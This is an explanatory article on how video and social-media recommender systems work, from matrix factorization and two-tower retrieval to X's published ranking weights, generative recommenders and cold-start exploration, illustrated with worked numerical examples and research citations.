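Koren and colleagues plotted selected films by the first two factors of a model of the Netflix Prize data to see what the factors meant. The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The second ran from quirky, critically acclaimed independent films, such as *Punch-Drunk Love* and *I Heart Huckabees*, to formulaic mainstream ones, such as *Armageddon* and *Runaway Bride*.

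Combinations of the two factors made sense as well. *Kill Bill: Vol. 1* and *Natural Born Killers*, both arty and violent, fell where independent films met lowbrow ones. *The Sound of Music* was among the mainstream films with serious female leads, and *The Wizard of Oz*, which appeals to almost everyone, was in the middle. But the chart placed *Annie Hall* beside *Citizen Kane*. The researchers noted that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors, and that a third factor separated them.

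The contest data contained customer numbers, film titles, dates and ratings, but no genres and nothing about the customers' sex or age. The model still arranged the films partly along lines that the researchers described by type of audience. This does not show that men and women rated the films differently, because the researchers based their descriptions on what they knew about the films. They chose the descriptions after seeing the films laid out on a graph, and did not test whether other people would choose the same ones.

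The first two factors are the easiest to interpret because they account for the broadest differences in the ratings. The researchers' predictions kept improving as they added factors, and their largest models had up to 1,500. They expected some factors to measure obvious qualities, such as comedy versus drama, and others to be "completely uninterpretable".

Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in reading data. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, they trained a model on readers' records for about 10,000 books and grouped the books by each book's strongest factor. The groups included children's classics and detective fiction, although the model had received no descriptions of the books. A language model later named the groups using the books' details, and the researchers judged by inspection how coherent the groups were.

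### What neural networks add

Matrix factorization scores a video by adding up a separate contribution from each factor, which causes difficulty when a video appeals to a combination of tastes. Suppose a video on how to lay a dance floor interests only people who like both repair and dance. For simplicity, let each viewer's repair and dance numbers be 1 or 0. The ideal score is 1 for a viewer with both interests and 0 for a viewer with only one. If the video's two weights are a and b, a viewer with both interests gets a + b, and a viewer with only one gets a or b. The best compromise is to set both weights to one third, which gives scores of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33.

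A neural network can produce exactly 1, 0 and 0 by adding the two interests, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. Matrix factorization could handle the dance-floor video by adding a third factor, but it might need another factor for the next combination of tastes. A network can build many combinations from the same few numbers.

It is less clear where in the system this flexibility should go. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) proposed replacing the dot product with a network of several layers, which would learn how to combine the viewer's and the video's embeddings. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues repeated the comparison between the two methods, with a carefully tuned dot product, in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020). For each person, the models had to rank one withheld item among 100 random ones. The dot product placed it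 in the top ten for 72.9 per cent of people in a MovieLens dataset, compared with 70.9 per cent for a version of the neural method. On data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, the figures were 89.0 and 87.8 per cent.

The researchers then trained networks on artificial data to imitate a dot product. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 simulated viewers, the network's error was still more than 0.02 higher than that of a true dot product. Netflix Prize contestants had taken about a year to improve by 0.01 on the same scale. A network can represent multiplication in principle, but it needs a lot of data to learn it.

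Many systems therefore use the network earlier, to turn the viewer's history and context, such as the device or the time of year, into an embedding. The last step is still a dot product with each video's embedding. In the six-viewer example, viewer 1's repair number was the sum of the weights of A and B. A network replaces that addition with a more complex calculation. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sports enthusiast who prefers water sports in summer and skiing in winter. If the time of year is an input, the same history can lead to a different embedding in each season.

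Addition also ignores the order in which a viewer watched the videos. Someone who moved from repair videos to dance videos last month gets the same numbers as someone who moved the other way, although they probably want different things tonight. Sequential models process the history as an ordered list, which lets them detect short-term intentions and changes of taste, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026).

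To find out how much these models rely on order, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, trained them on ordinary histories and then shuffled the histories of the people in the test. They counted how often the next item was among the model's top ten suggestions. For one widely used model, SASRec, the results on four of the 15 datasets were as follows:

| Dataset | Original order | Shuffled |
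|---|---|---|
| 30Music (music listening) | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Foursquare (visits to places) | 35.3% | 32.8% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Order mattered a great deal for music and hardly at all for reviews of businesses. None of the datasets came from a video feed. MovieLens is the closest in subject, but it records the order in which people rated films, which may differ from the order in which they watched them. The test also measures how much worse a model trained on ordered histories performs when the order is removed, so a model that never used order might do better than the shuffled figures suggest.

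The effect of shuffling can also depend on which people and games are included. In a video-games dataset, shuffling reduced another accuracy measure by 38 per cent when Klenitskiy and colleagues left out people and games with fewer than five records, but by 6 per cent when they left out only people with fewer than two. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) also found little change in average accuracy after shuffling histories in a video-games dataset.

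Matrix factorization is still useful despite newer methods. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) compared it with other approaches, including a neural method and written profiles of users, and found it the most accurate of the standard methods at predicting ratings.

### Sparse records

The six-viewer table is 42 per cent full, far fuller than any real platform's. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) used about 9.1 million ratings of Amazon fashion products by 1.1 million people, or about eight each. Only 0.0042 per cent of the possible pairs of person and product had a rating. The researchers still found features linked to women's clothing in a model trained without product descriptions.

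A model that can learn the tastes of a whole population may still be unable to learn those of one person. Viewer 3's recommendation depends on a single watch of A and two other people's watches of B. If viewer 1's watch of B were missing from the log, viewer 3's score for B would fall from 0.485 to 0.354. A viewer with no records has a 0 for both factors and therefore a score of 0 for every video, so the model has no basis for preferring one video to another.

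### Viewers with several tastes

A viewer who watched A and C would have a value of 0.788 for both repair and dance. The two-factor model can represent both tastes because it has a separate factor for each, and it gives B and D the same score of 0.485. Real platforms have far more tastes than factors, so different tastes have to share factors.

Suppose the two-factor model also had to cover gardening, and gave a gardening video a weight of 0.5 on each factor. The viewer's score for that video would be 0.788 × 0.5 + 0.788 × 0.5 = 0.788. The model would rank the gardening video above both B and D, even though the viewer has shown an interest only in repair and dance.

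One remedy is to give each viewer several embeddings and score a video by the one that matches it best. With one embedding for repair and another for dance, the gardening video would score only 0.394, and B and D would score higher. Li and colleagues trace the popularity of this approach to MIND, a 2019 system for the homepage of the Chinese shopping app Tmall, and count 172 papers on it by March 2025.

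*MIMA* (2026) describes "interest collapse", in which a viewer's separate embeddings can drift together during training until they all represent much the same thing. The paper attributes this to the usual practice of training on one chosen item at a time, which does little to keep the embeddings apart. It proposes training on all the items that a person clicked in the same request, so that the embeddings have to compete for them.

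### Shared accounts

An account may also mix the tastes of several people. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) gives a family's smart television as the typical case. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) studied accounts on the streaming services Wavve and Watcha that had at least four to six users, some of whom didn't know one another. One account owner had looked online for a replacement when a member left, so the tastes behind an account can change suddenly.

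In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) tried to separate people who shared an account, using only its ratings. Matrix factorization uses one list of numbers to explain all of an account's ratings. If two people share the account, two lists may fit much better. One of their methods first assigns the films at random to two imaginary people and fits a list of numbers to each person's ratings. It then reassigns each film to the person whose list better predicts its rating, refits the lists, and repeats these two steps.

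To check their methods, the researchers merged the ratings of the two people in each of 272 real households. They could flag about 70 per cent of the shared accounts, but 40 per cent of the accounts they flagged had only one user. In the shared accounts they found, they matched more than 60 per cent of the films to the right person, compared with about 50 per cent by guessing. They then examined 54,404 Netflix accounts with at least 500 film ratings each, and concluded with high confidence that 4,072 were shared. The Netflix data do not record households, so nobody could check that figure.

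Sharing an account also makes proxy features unreliable. If a grandfather and his granddaughter watch all four videos on one account, its repair and dance numbers are both 1.40. The repair factor then places the account's owner among the over-60s, while the dance factor places the owner among the under-30s.

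## How the features select and rank videos

Each time someone opens an app, the platform has to turn that person's embedding into a page of videos almost instantly. Retrieval first finds candidates among millions of videos, and ranking then puts them in order.

The fullest public example is the For You feed on X, which mixes videos with photos and text posts. The company, then called Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. In January 2026 it published the code of a new system, but withheld the weights the system gives to different reactions "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. It released those weights in August, along with more of its filters and model settings, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

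### Retrieval with two towers

A two-tower model has two neural networks that work separately until the last step. One turns the viewer's history and context into an embedding, and the other turns a video into an embedding of the same length. The last step takes the dot product of the two embeddings, which is the retrieval score. *Scaling deep retrieval with TensorFlow Recommenders and Vertex AI Matching Engine* (Wortz and Totten, 2023) uses this design to recommend playlists.

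On X, a two-tower model finds posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. In its January documentation, X (2026) describes the viewer's tower as a transformer, a type of neural network best known from language models, which can relate any item in a sequence to any other. Its input is the viewer's recent actions. The tower for posts is much simpler, with two layers that combine an embedding of the post with an embedding of its author, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. Both towers scale their outputs to a length of 1, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two outputs point in the same direction.

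With embeddings of just three numbers, a viewer at (0.6, 0.8, 0) might have these scores for three videos:

| Video | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz lesson | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| Bicycle repair | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| Dance clip | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |

Training adjusts both towers so that the video the viewer actually watched next scores higher than the others. The usual objective divides each score by a constant τ, called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with the same formula as YouTube's 2016 retrieval model, known as softmax. It then penalises the model for giving the watched video a low probability:

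loss = −log p(watched video)

The temperature controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. With τ at 1, the jazz lesson would have a probability of only 43 per cent, even though it matches the viewer almost perfectly. With τ at 0.1, the three probabilities are 96.6, 2.6 and 0.8 per cent.

If the viewer watched the jazz lesson next, the loss is only 0.03 and training changes very little. If the viewer watched the dance clip, the loss is 4.83, and training moves the viewer's embedding towards the dance clip's and away from the average of all three videos' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. That average is about (0.80, 0.58, 0.01), so the viewer's embedding moves in the direction (−0.80, 0.02, 0.79). Its first number falls, its third rises, and its second hardly changes.

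Keeping the towers separate saves a great deal of computation, because the platform can compute its videos' embeddings in advance and run the viewer's tower once per visit. But the viewer's tower has to compress the whole history into one embedding before the system considers any particular video. A few old views of piano repair videos may barely affect this embedding, although they would matter a great deal for a new video about tuning a piano.

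### Approximate search

Even with a calculation as simple as a dot product, comparing one viewer with 100 million posts takes 25.6 billion multiplications if each embedding has 256 numbers. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the best matches without checking every post.

One method sorts the embeddings into groups of similar posts in advance. Suppose there are 10,000 groups of 10,000 posts each. The program compares the viewer's embedding with the centre of each group, picks the 20 closest groups, and checks only the 200,000 posts in them. It computes 210,000 dot products instead of 100 million, almost 500 times fewer. But if an excellent match is in the twenty-first closest group, the search misses it and the ranking model never scores it.

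X also uses approximate search, according to its documentation. In *xAI*, Bessi (2026) examined the code of the small demonstration model X released in May 2026 and found that it instead compares the viewer with every post in a sample collection. A separate program keeps recent posts in memory and looks up those from accounts the viewer follows, without using a similarity score. The system merges these with the posts found by search, which gives it a few thousand candidates for each request.

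### How X's ranking model uses a history

X's ranking model is also a transformer, but it processes the viewer's history together with the candidates. The input includes each past post, its author, what the viewer did, and which part of the app they were using. For each candidate, it includes the post, its author and the part of the app.

X uses several formulas that each convert a post's or account's identification number into a row of a shared table, and the model adds up those rows to get the embedding. Storing a separate embedding for every post and account would take an enormous table. Two posts may share one row by coincidence, but they are very unlikely to share all of them. Bessi found that the retrieval and ranking models have separate tables, so the same post has a different embedding in each.

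A transformer combines these inputs through a calculation called attention. For each candidate, it scores the relevance of each past action, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the history. Suppose a viewer has watched a jazz recital to the end, skipped a dance clip and liked a repair video. If the candidate is a piano lesson, the relevance scores might be 2, 0 and 0, which give the recital a share of 79 per cent and the other two about 11 per cent each. If the candidate is another dance clip, the skipped clip might get the 79 per cent. The same history therefore has a different effect on each candidate. A two-tower model can't do this because it uses the same viewer embedding for every candidate. Real models repeat the calculation many times. X's demonstration model uses four sets of relevance scores in each of two layers, and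 Bessi expects the live model to be far larger.

X blocks attention between candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts scored with it, and X can reuse that score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes a store that keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. If a viewer refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 candidates are available, the system skips retrieval and scoring. But because the model scores each post separately, it cannot lower the score of the tenth near-identical clip for being repetitive, so X has to add variety to the feed in a later step.

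The model predicts what this viewer would do with the post, such as like it, reply, copy its link or report it. It also predicts amounts, such as how many seconds the viewer would spend on the post. The January version made 19 predictions for each post, and the August version makes about 60.

### Scoring two videos

To turn these predictions into a single score, X multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

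score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The table below applies this formula to two imaginary videos, a piano lesson and a filmed political argument. The weights come from the August code, as reported in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). Social Media Today gives matching figures for the main actions. The predictions are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points | Argument: prediction | Argument: points |
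|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.060 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 8% | 0.040 |
| Video quality view | 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.025 |
| Seconds spent on the post | 0.004 | 25 | 0.100 | 30 | 0.120 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
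| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| **Total** | | | **0.231** | | **0.162** |

The argument gets more points from positive reactions (0.405 against 0.255), but the lesson has the higher total. This is because a 1-in-250 chance that the viewer taps "Not interested" subtracts more from the argument's score than the expected replies add. For another viewer, who has replied to many such arguments and never rejected one, the model might predict almost no chance of that tap, and the argument would score well above the lesson.

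Time spent has the smallest weight in the table but adds the most to the lesson's score, because the model multiplies that weight by 25 seconds rather than by a fraction. The example assumes that the model supplies plain seconds. According to the walkthrough, the live system may rescale its predictions, which would change the size of this contribution. The example also omits both the actions with small effects and a constant that the code adds to positive scores.

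The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the reports and likes a post has already received. After the weights appeared, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. If people hardly ever copy links, the predicted probability will be tiny for almost every post, so it needs a large weight to affect the order. Past reports can still matter indirectly, for instance if the model learns from them which posts people tend to report.

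A quality view, which codepointer describes as watching a video to completion, counts only if the video is at least ten seconds long, so finishing an eight-second clip adds nothing to its score for quality views. In 2023, the nearest equivalent was watching at least half of a video, which had a weight of 0.005, according to Social Media Today. A 100 per cent chance of someone watching half therefore added only as much to the score as a 1 per cent chance of a like.

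### Adjustments and filters

X then adjusts the scores using a series of rules. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the post is from an account the viewer doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the viewer does follow.

To prevent one account from filling the feed, X also reduces the scores of each author's later posts. The multiplier for the post in position n, counting the author's highest-scoring post as 0, is

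(1 − 0.25) × 0.5ⁿ + 0.25

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent. No post keeps less than 25 per cent, however many there are.

These rules can reverse the order of the two videos. Suppose the argument is an original post from an account the viewer follows, and the viewer doesn't follow the piano teacher. The lesson's score falls to 0.231 × 0.75 = 0.173, still just above the argument's 0.162. If the candidates also include a higher-scoring post from the teacher, the lesson's score falls again, to 0.108, and the argument ranks above it.

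The argument's lead would be much larger if its author and the viewer followed each other, because X would then add 15 to the weight for replies to an original post, raising it from 5 to 20. The 3 per cent chance of a reply would add 0.60 points instead of 0.15, bringing the argument's total to 0.612. The higher weight would add almost nothing to the score of a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to reply to.

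Other adjustments reserve a chance for one little-seen post by a small account, and rearrange roughly the top 150 posts to keep similar ones apart. A setting of 0.65 controls how much the rearrangement favours high scores over variety. Fifty posts remain after this process, and up to 35 of them reach the feed. The others are spares to replace posts that the final safety checks remove. The module that inserts advertisements can then move posts again, so that each advertisement appears next to content that X considers safe for the brand.

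Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, posts that are too old or that the viewer has already seen, paid content the viewer cannot open, and posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted words. After scoring, other filters remove deleted posts, spam and violent material. These later checks are stricter for recommended posts than for posts from followed accounts. According to the walkthrough, following an author removes 26 checks, so a post may reach the author's followers but nobody else. One filter, which exists only because of Brazilian electoral law, keeps certain posts out of recommendations during the country's 2026 elections. The programmers quoted the statute in the code above it.

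### The claim about hand-engineered features

X (2026) claims in the description accompanying its code to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A hand-engineered feature is an input that someone designed because they expected it to be useful, such as the number of times a viewer liked an author's posts in the past month.

The 2023 system depended heavily on such features. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how it gathered about 1,500 candidates, half of them from followed accounts, and narrowed them down with a simple model. A neural network then scored the rest using several thousand features of the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement. The transformer in X's January release needs none of these counts and averages. If a viewer often likes an author's posts, the individual likes are in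 the viewer's history, and the model can learn from them directly.

The claim is much less convincing for the whole system. The May release added a program that estimates how much the accounts a viewer follows overlap with those an author follows. It uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of accounts that both follow divided by the number that either follows. If the viewer follows 200 accounts and the author follows 300, with 100 in common, the similarity is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. To avoid comparing the full lists for every candidate, X keeps a summary of 256 numbers for each person and estimates the similarity from the share of positions where the two summaries match. In this example, about 64 of the 256 would match. Bessi calls such inputs "feature engineering in disguise", because a person decided that this overlap was worth measuring and wrote the code to measure it.

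Aras reports in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that one step in the May code attaches a guess about the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, to the request for recommendations. For a new account, the system makes a guess if none is stored; for an older one, it uses only a stored guess. The code also has a place for demographic information. The published code does not show what the system does with either, so we cannot conclude that X ranks posts by gender. But if the guess reaches the ranking model, the model has an explicit estimate of gender, which it would otherwise have to represent through proxy features.

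The same document that announces the end of hand-engineered features also lists the filters, the reduction for repeated authors and the adjustment for accounts not followed. Its wording allows for this, since X claims to have removed only "most" heuristics, or rules of thumb. The work is divided roughly as follows:

| Part of the system | Learned from data | Set by people |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Embeddings and the parameters of both towers | Which sources to search and how many posts to take |
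| Predictions | The chance of each action by this viewer | Which actions to predict and what information to supply |
| Score | Nothing in the standard version | The weights and the decision to add the results |
| Adjustments | Nothing in the main multipliers | Discounts for repeated authors and accounts not followed |
| Filters | Classifiers that recognise spam and other material | Which categories to remove, and from whose feeds |

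The choice of which actions to predict can matter as much as the weights. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* points out that the January model did not predict whether a viewer would open an external link. A video meant mainly to send people to a full documentary elsewhere therefore got no credit in its score for doing so, however accurate the model's predictions were. The August code includes this action, with a weight of 0.2.

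The numbers in the right-hand column are also easy to misjudge until someone publishes them. In May, the code included a multiplier for posts that new viewers see from accounts they do not follow, but did not give its value. Bessi assumed that it boosted these posts, because new viewers follow too few accounts to fill a feed. In August, what appears to be the same multiplier had a value of 0.00001, which would remove nearly all of these posts, and X had switched it off by default. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found the same difficulty in X's older repository after its 2025 update, because many of its values came from outside the code. Published values may also soon become outdated. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter updated its published weights soon after the 2023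 release.

### Weights and the form of the score

Between 2023 and August 2026, X cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5 and kept the weights for reposts and likes at 1 and 0.5. Despite its size, this cut may have had little effect on the order of posts. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts would spread. When they substituted the new weights, the order of posts had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order.

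One study examined why posts that link to unreliable news sites get as much exposure as they do. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites drew more reposts and fewer replies. X's formula adds together the weighted chances of each response, so a high chance of a repost or a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. The researchers tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74.3 per cent of them increased the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sites.

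Changing the formula worked better. Li and Gao reduced a post's whole score when the model predicted few replies and quotes, so that likes and reposts alone could no longer rank it highly. At one setting, this lowered the share of exposure for posts with unreliable links by about 8 per cent, without reducing the exposure of posts with reliable ones. This was a simulation, and the researchers judged reliability by the website a post linked to, not by whether the post was true. Still, the result suggests that the decision to add the predictions together, which people made and training cannot change, may matter more than the individual weights.

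### Systems that generate recommendations

Other companies have also replaced hand-built features with long sequences of actions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) described HSTU, a transformer-like model developed at Meta. It treats a person's history like a text in which items alternate with the person's responses to them. The model ranks a video by adding it to the end of the sequence and predicting the person's response, and it retrieves videos by predicting the next item. Many of the counts that engineers used to supply became unnecessary because the sequence already contained the events they counted.

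A version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4 per cent in online tests, in which the company compares groups of people given different systems. The researchers also found that the model's quality kept improving predictably as they increased training computation over a thousandfold range. This pattern, already seen in language models, gave platforms a reason to invest in much larger recommenders.

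Kuaishou, the short-video company that ran the random-video experiment, combined retrieval and ranking in a single model. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each video by a short series of codes derived from its content. To recommend a video, the model generates the codes one at a time, choosing each one based on the viewer's history and the codes before it. If it generates 812, then 40, then 3307, the system looks up the video with that series. At each step, the model keeps several promising series, so it can produce a list of videos without first collecting thousands of candidates and scoring each one.

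Imitating past viewing would teach such a model to reproduce what the old system showed people. OneRec therefore has a second stage of training, in which the model generates several lists for a viewer and a separate reward model scores them. Training then makes the highest-scoring list more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. In online tests on Kuaishou's main feed, OneRec increased watch time by 1.6 per cent. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reported that total time spent in the app rose by 0.54 per cent on Kuaishou and 1.24 per cent on its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. For someone who uses the main app for two hours a day, 0.54 per cent is about 39 seconds. These percentages are not comparable with Meta's 12.4 per cent, which measured a particular kind of engagement rather than total time.

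*PLUM* (2025), by researchers at Google and YouTube, similarly adapts a language model to generate the codes of YouTube videos. X's published system, by contrast, still uses separate models for retrieval and ranking.

A model that generates recommendations directly doesn't use a list of weights like X's to turn predictions into a ranking, but people still decide what it is trained to achieve. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that Kuaishou's engineers based partly on viewing time. Because long videos would otherwise have an advantage, they compared each view with the same person's earlier viewing of videos of similar length.

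## How a new video finds its audience

The six-viewer model can recommend videos A to D because somebody has already watched them. A video uploaded a minute ago has no engagement records, so collaborative filtering has no data for recommending it. This is called the cold-start problem, and it never goes away because new videos keep arriving. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* that more than 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute.

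### Video E

Suppose someone uploads a video E to the six-viewer platform, which shows it to viewers 1 and 2. Both watch it. To place E on the repair factor, we keep the viewers' numbers fixed and apply the same least-squares rule as before. Viewers 1 and 2 each have a repair number of 1.404, so E's value is

(1.404 + 1.404) ÷ (1.404² + 1.404²) = 0.712

Viewer 3 has a repair number of 0.788, so E's score for viewer 3 is 0.788 × 0.712 = 0.56. That is higher than B's 0.485, so E now comes first among the videos viewer 3 has not watched. E's score for each of the three dance viewers is 0.

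The model never used E's pictures, sound or title. If E had been a recording of a choir and the same two people had watched it, viewer 3's score for it would still have been 0.56.

The zeros for the dance viewers reflect a lack of evidence. Viewers 1 and 2 have dance numbers of 0, so any dance value for E would fit the records equally well. Regularisation, the penalty on large numbers, then sets that value to 0. The dance viewers might love E, but the ranking treats them as if they had no interest in it.

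The calculation also leaves out viewer 3's blank, because the platform had not yet offered E to viewer 3. If the platform now offers E and viewer 3 watches it, E's repair value rises to 0.788, the same as A's. If viewer 3 ignores it, the value falls to 0.615, the same as B's. For the next viewer with a similar history, E's score is then 0.62 in the first case and 0.485 in the second.

Wider promotion is largely this step repeated. Reactions change E's embedding, the new embedding changes which viewers E scores well with, and some of those viewers react in turn. But something outside this loop has to choose the first viewers.

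### Traffic reserved for exploration

Exploration means showing a video partly to find out how people respond, even though another video has a higher predicted score. After the retrieval stage finds new items, they must also rank high enough to be seen. In *PinEqualizer* (2026), Pinterest engineers followed new items through each stage of one of the company's feeds. Retrieval returned new items at about the same rate as old ones, but ranking then placed most of them too low for people to see.

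Wang and colleagues avoided this competition by reserving one place in the recommendations for videos that were new or had few positive reactions. Their paper describes the platform only as a commercial one with billions of users, but another Google paper, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, identifies the system as YouTube's. The reserved place has its own small pipeline:

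1. A two-tower model picks 50 candidates using features such as topic, language and average rating.
2. A filter removes videos that have already had enough views for the main system to take over.
3. A fast scoring program cuts the rest to ten, using the latest reactions.
4. The main ranking model chooses one of the ten.

The engineers removed each video's identification number and popularity from the two-tower model's inputs. The model could use these to memorise who liked established videos, which doesn't help with new ones. After the change, it had to learn what kinds of viewer like what kinds of video. The number of videos that received 1,000 impressions in a day increased by 3.3 per cent, and the time people spent on new videos increased by 2.6 per cent.

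The fast scoring program estimates how often an impression leads to a "good" click, one followed by at least ten seconds on the video. For a video with x good clicks from n impressions, the estimate is

(α + x) ÷ (α + β + n)

where α and β describe how new videos usually perform. Suppose α is 2 and β is 38, so that an untested video starts at 2 ÷ 40 = 5 per cent. After 3 good clicks from 20 impressions, its raw rate is 15 per cent but its estimate is only 5 ÷ 60 = 8.3 per cent. After 150 good clicks from 1,000 impressions, the estimate is 14.6 per cent, because there is now enough evidence to outweigh the starting assumption.

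The program uses Thompson sampling instead of just picking the videos with the highest estimates. It draws a random value for each video from the range of rates that are plausible given its record, then picks the ten videos with the highest draws. An untested video and one with 50 good clicks from 1,000 impressions both have an estimate of 5 per cent, but the untested video has about a 9 per cent chance of drawing a value above 10 per cent, while the tested one has practically none. Videos with uncertain rates therefore get occasional trials, which become rarer if the results are poor.

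Measuring the benefit took an unusual experiment. In an ordinary test, both groups of viewers choose from the same videos, so a video that gained its first audience in one group would soon turn up in the other. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the viewers, and each group could see only its own share. Over a month, the reserved place had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
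|---|---|
| Videos with more than 1,000 impressions in a day | +7.2% |
| Positive reactions to videos up to seven days old | +2.52% |
| Time spent on videos from small channels | +5.5% |
| Time spent on the platform overall | −0.12% |

More videos also went on to attract viewers through the main system after leaving the reserved place. This matters more than the extra impressions, which the engineers had created themselves by reserving the place. Creators uploaded more videos as well, and the increase was still growing at the end of the month. Viewing time fell slightly, which helps explain why the platform reserved only one place.

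### Rapid retraining

The first viewers' reactions to a new video do little to help the model recommend it until the model has learned from them. In the main system that Wang and colleagues describe, that learning took 18 to 24 hours, and sometimes days. They built a simpler model for new videos that trained for about an hour at a time on the latest 15 minutes of reactions, which cut the delay to a couple of hours.

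Used alone, the faster model hurt the newest videos because it had nothing to learn from until somebody reacted to them. It reduced the number of videos with 1,000 daily impressions by 1.79 per cent compared with the content-based model. The engineers therefore combined the two models. The content-based model handled videos with fewer than 200 positive reactions and served 80 per cent of requests, while the faster model served the other 20 per cent with videos that already had some reactions. The combination raised the number of videos with 1,000 daily impressions by 0.65 per cent.

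ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has cut the delay to minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that trains continuously on incoming reactions. Its models take up several terabytes, far too much to copy every minute. Only a small share of the embeddings change in that time, so the system sends just those to the computers that produce recommendations. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change, the update is about 400 megabytes. The network's other parameters change slowly, so the system sends them once a day.

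To test whether more frequent updates improve predictions, the researchers trained a model on five days of advertising clicks and tested it on the next two. They measured how often it scored a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. It did so about 79.4 per cent of the time without further training, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours, 79.78 per cent with hourly updates, and 79.80 per cent with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours produced most of the gain, although advertisements in a fixed dataset may change less quickly than videos in a feed. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, a product ByteDance offers to other businesses, as a user of the system, but does not describe TikTok's own feed.

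*Monolith* also describes a rule that works against new videos. The system gives an item its own embedding only after the item has appeared a certain number of times, both to save memory and because embeddings trained on only a few events are unreliable. The model may therefore learn nothing specific to a video from the first reactions to it.

### Semantic IDs

Most recommenders identify each video by an arbitrary number, so they can't link two recordings of the same concert until people watch them. A Semantic ID replaces this number with a series of codes based on the video's content, like those OneRec generates, and similar videos share their first codes.

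The usual method is residual quantisation. A network first turns the video's content into an embedding. A program then finds the closest entry in a fixed list, records that entry's position as the first code, and subtracts the entry from the embedding. It repeats this with the remainder and a second list, and so on. Suppose the embedding is (0.9, 0.6) and the closest entry in the first list is number 812, at (1.0, 0.4). The remainder is (−0.1, 0.2). If the closest entry in the second list is number 40, at (−0.1, 0.1), the ID begins 812-40. The two entries add up to (0.9, 0.5), which is close to the original embedding. Later codes record finer details.

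A model can then learn one set of numbers for all videos whose codes begin with 812 and another for those whose codes begin with 812-40, and add them together. In the six-viewer example, suppose A, B and E share a first code because all three are about repairs, and this code's repair value is 0.70, the average of A's and B's. E starts with that value when it is uploaded. Before anyone has watched E, viewer 3's score for it is 0.55, almost the same as the score after two people had watched it.

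*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube builds such codes from a video's text, images and sound. During training, the network learns to give similar representations to videos that people often watch together, so viewers' behaviour determines which differences in content affect the codes. Once trained, the network needs only the content to produce a code for a new upload. In a simplified test, removing the co-viewing step reduced the share of cases in which the model's top ten included the right video from 14.4 to 12.6 per cent.

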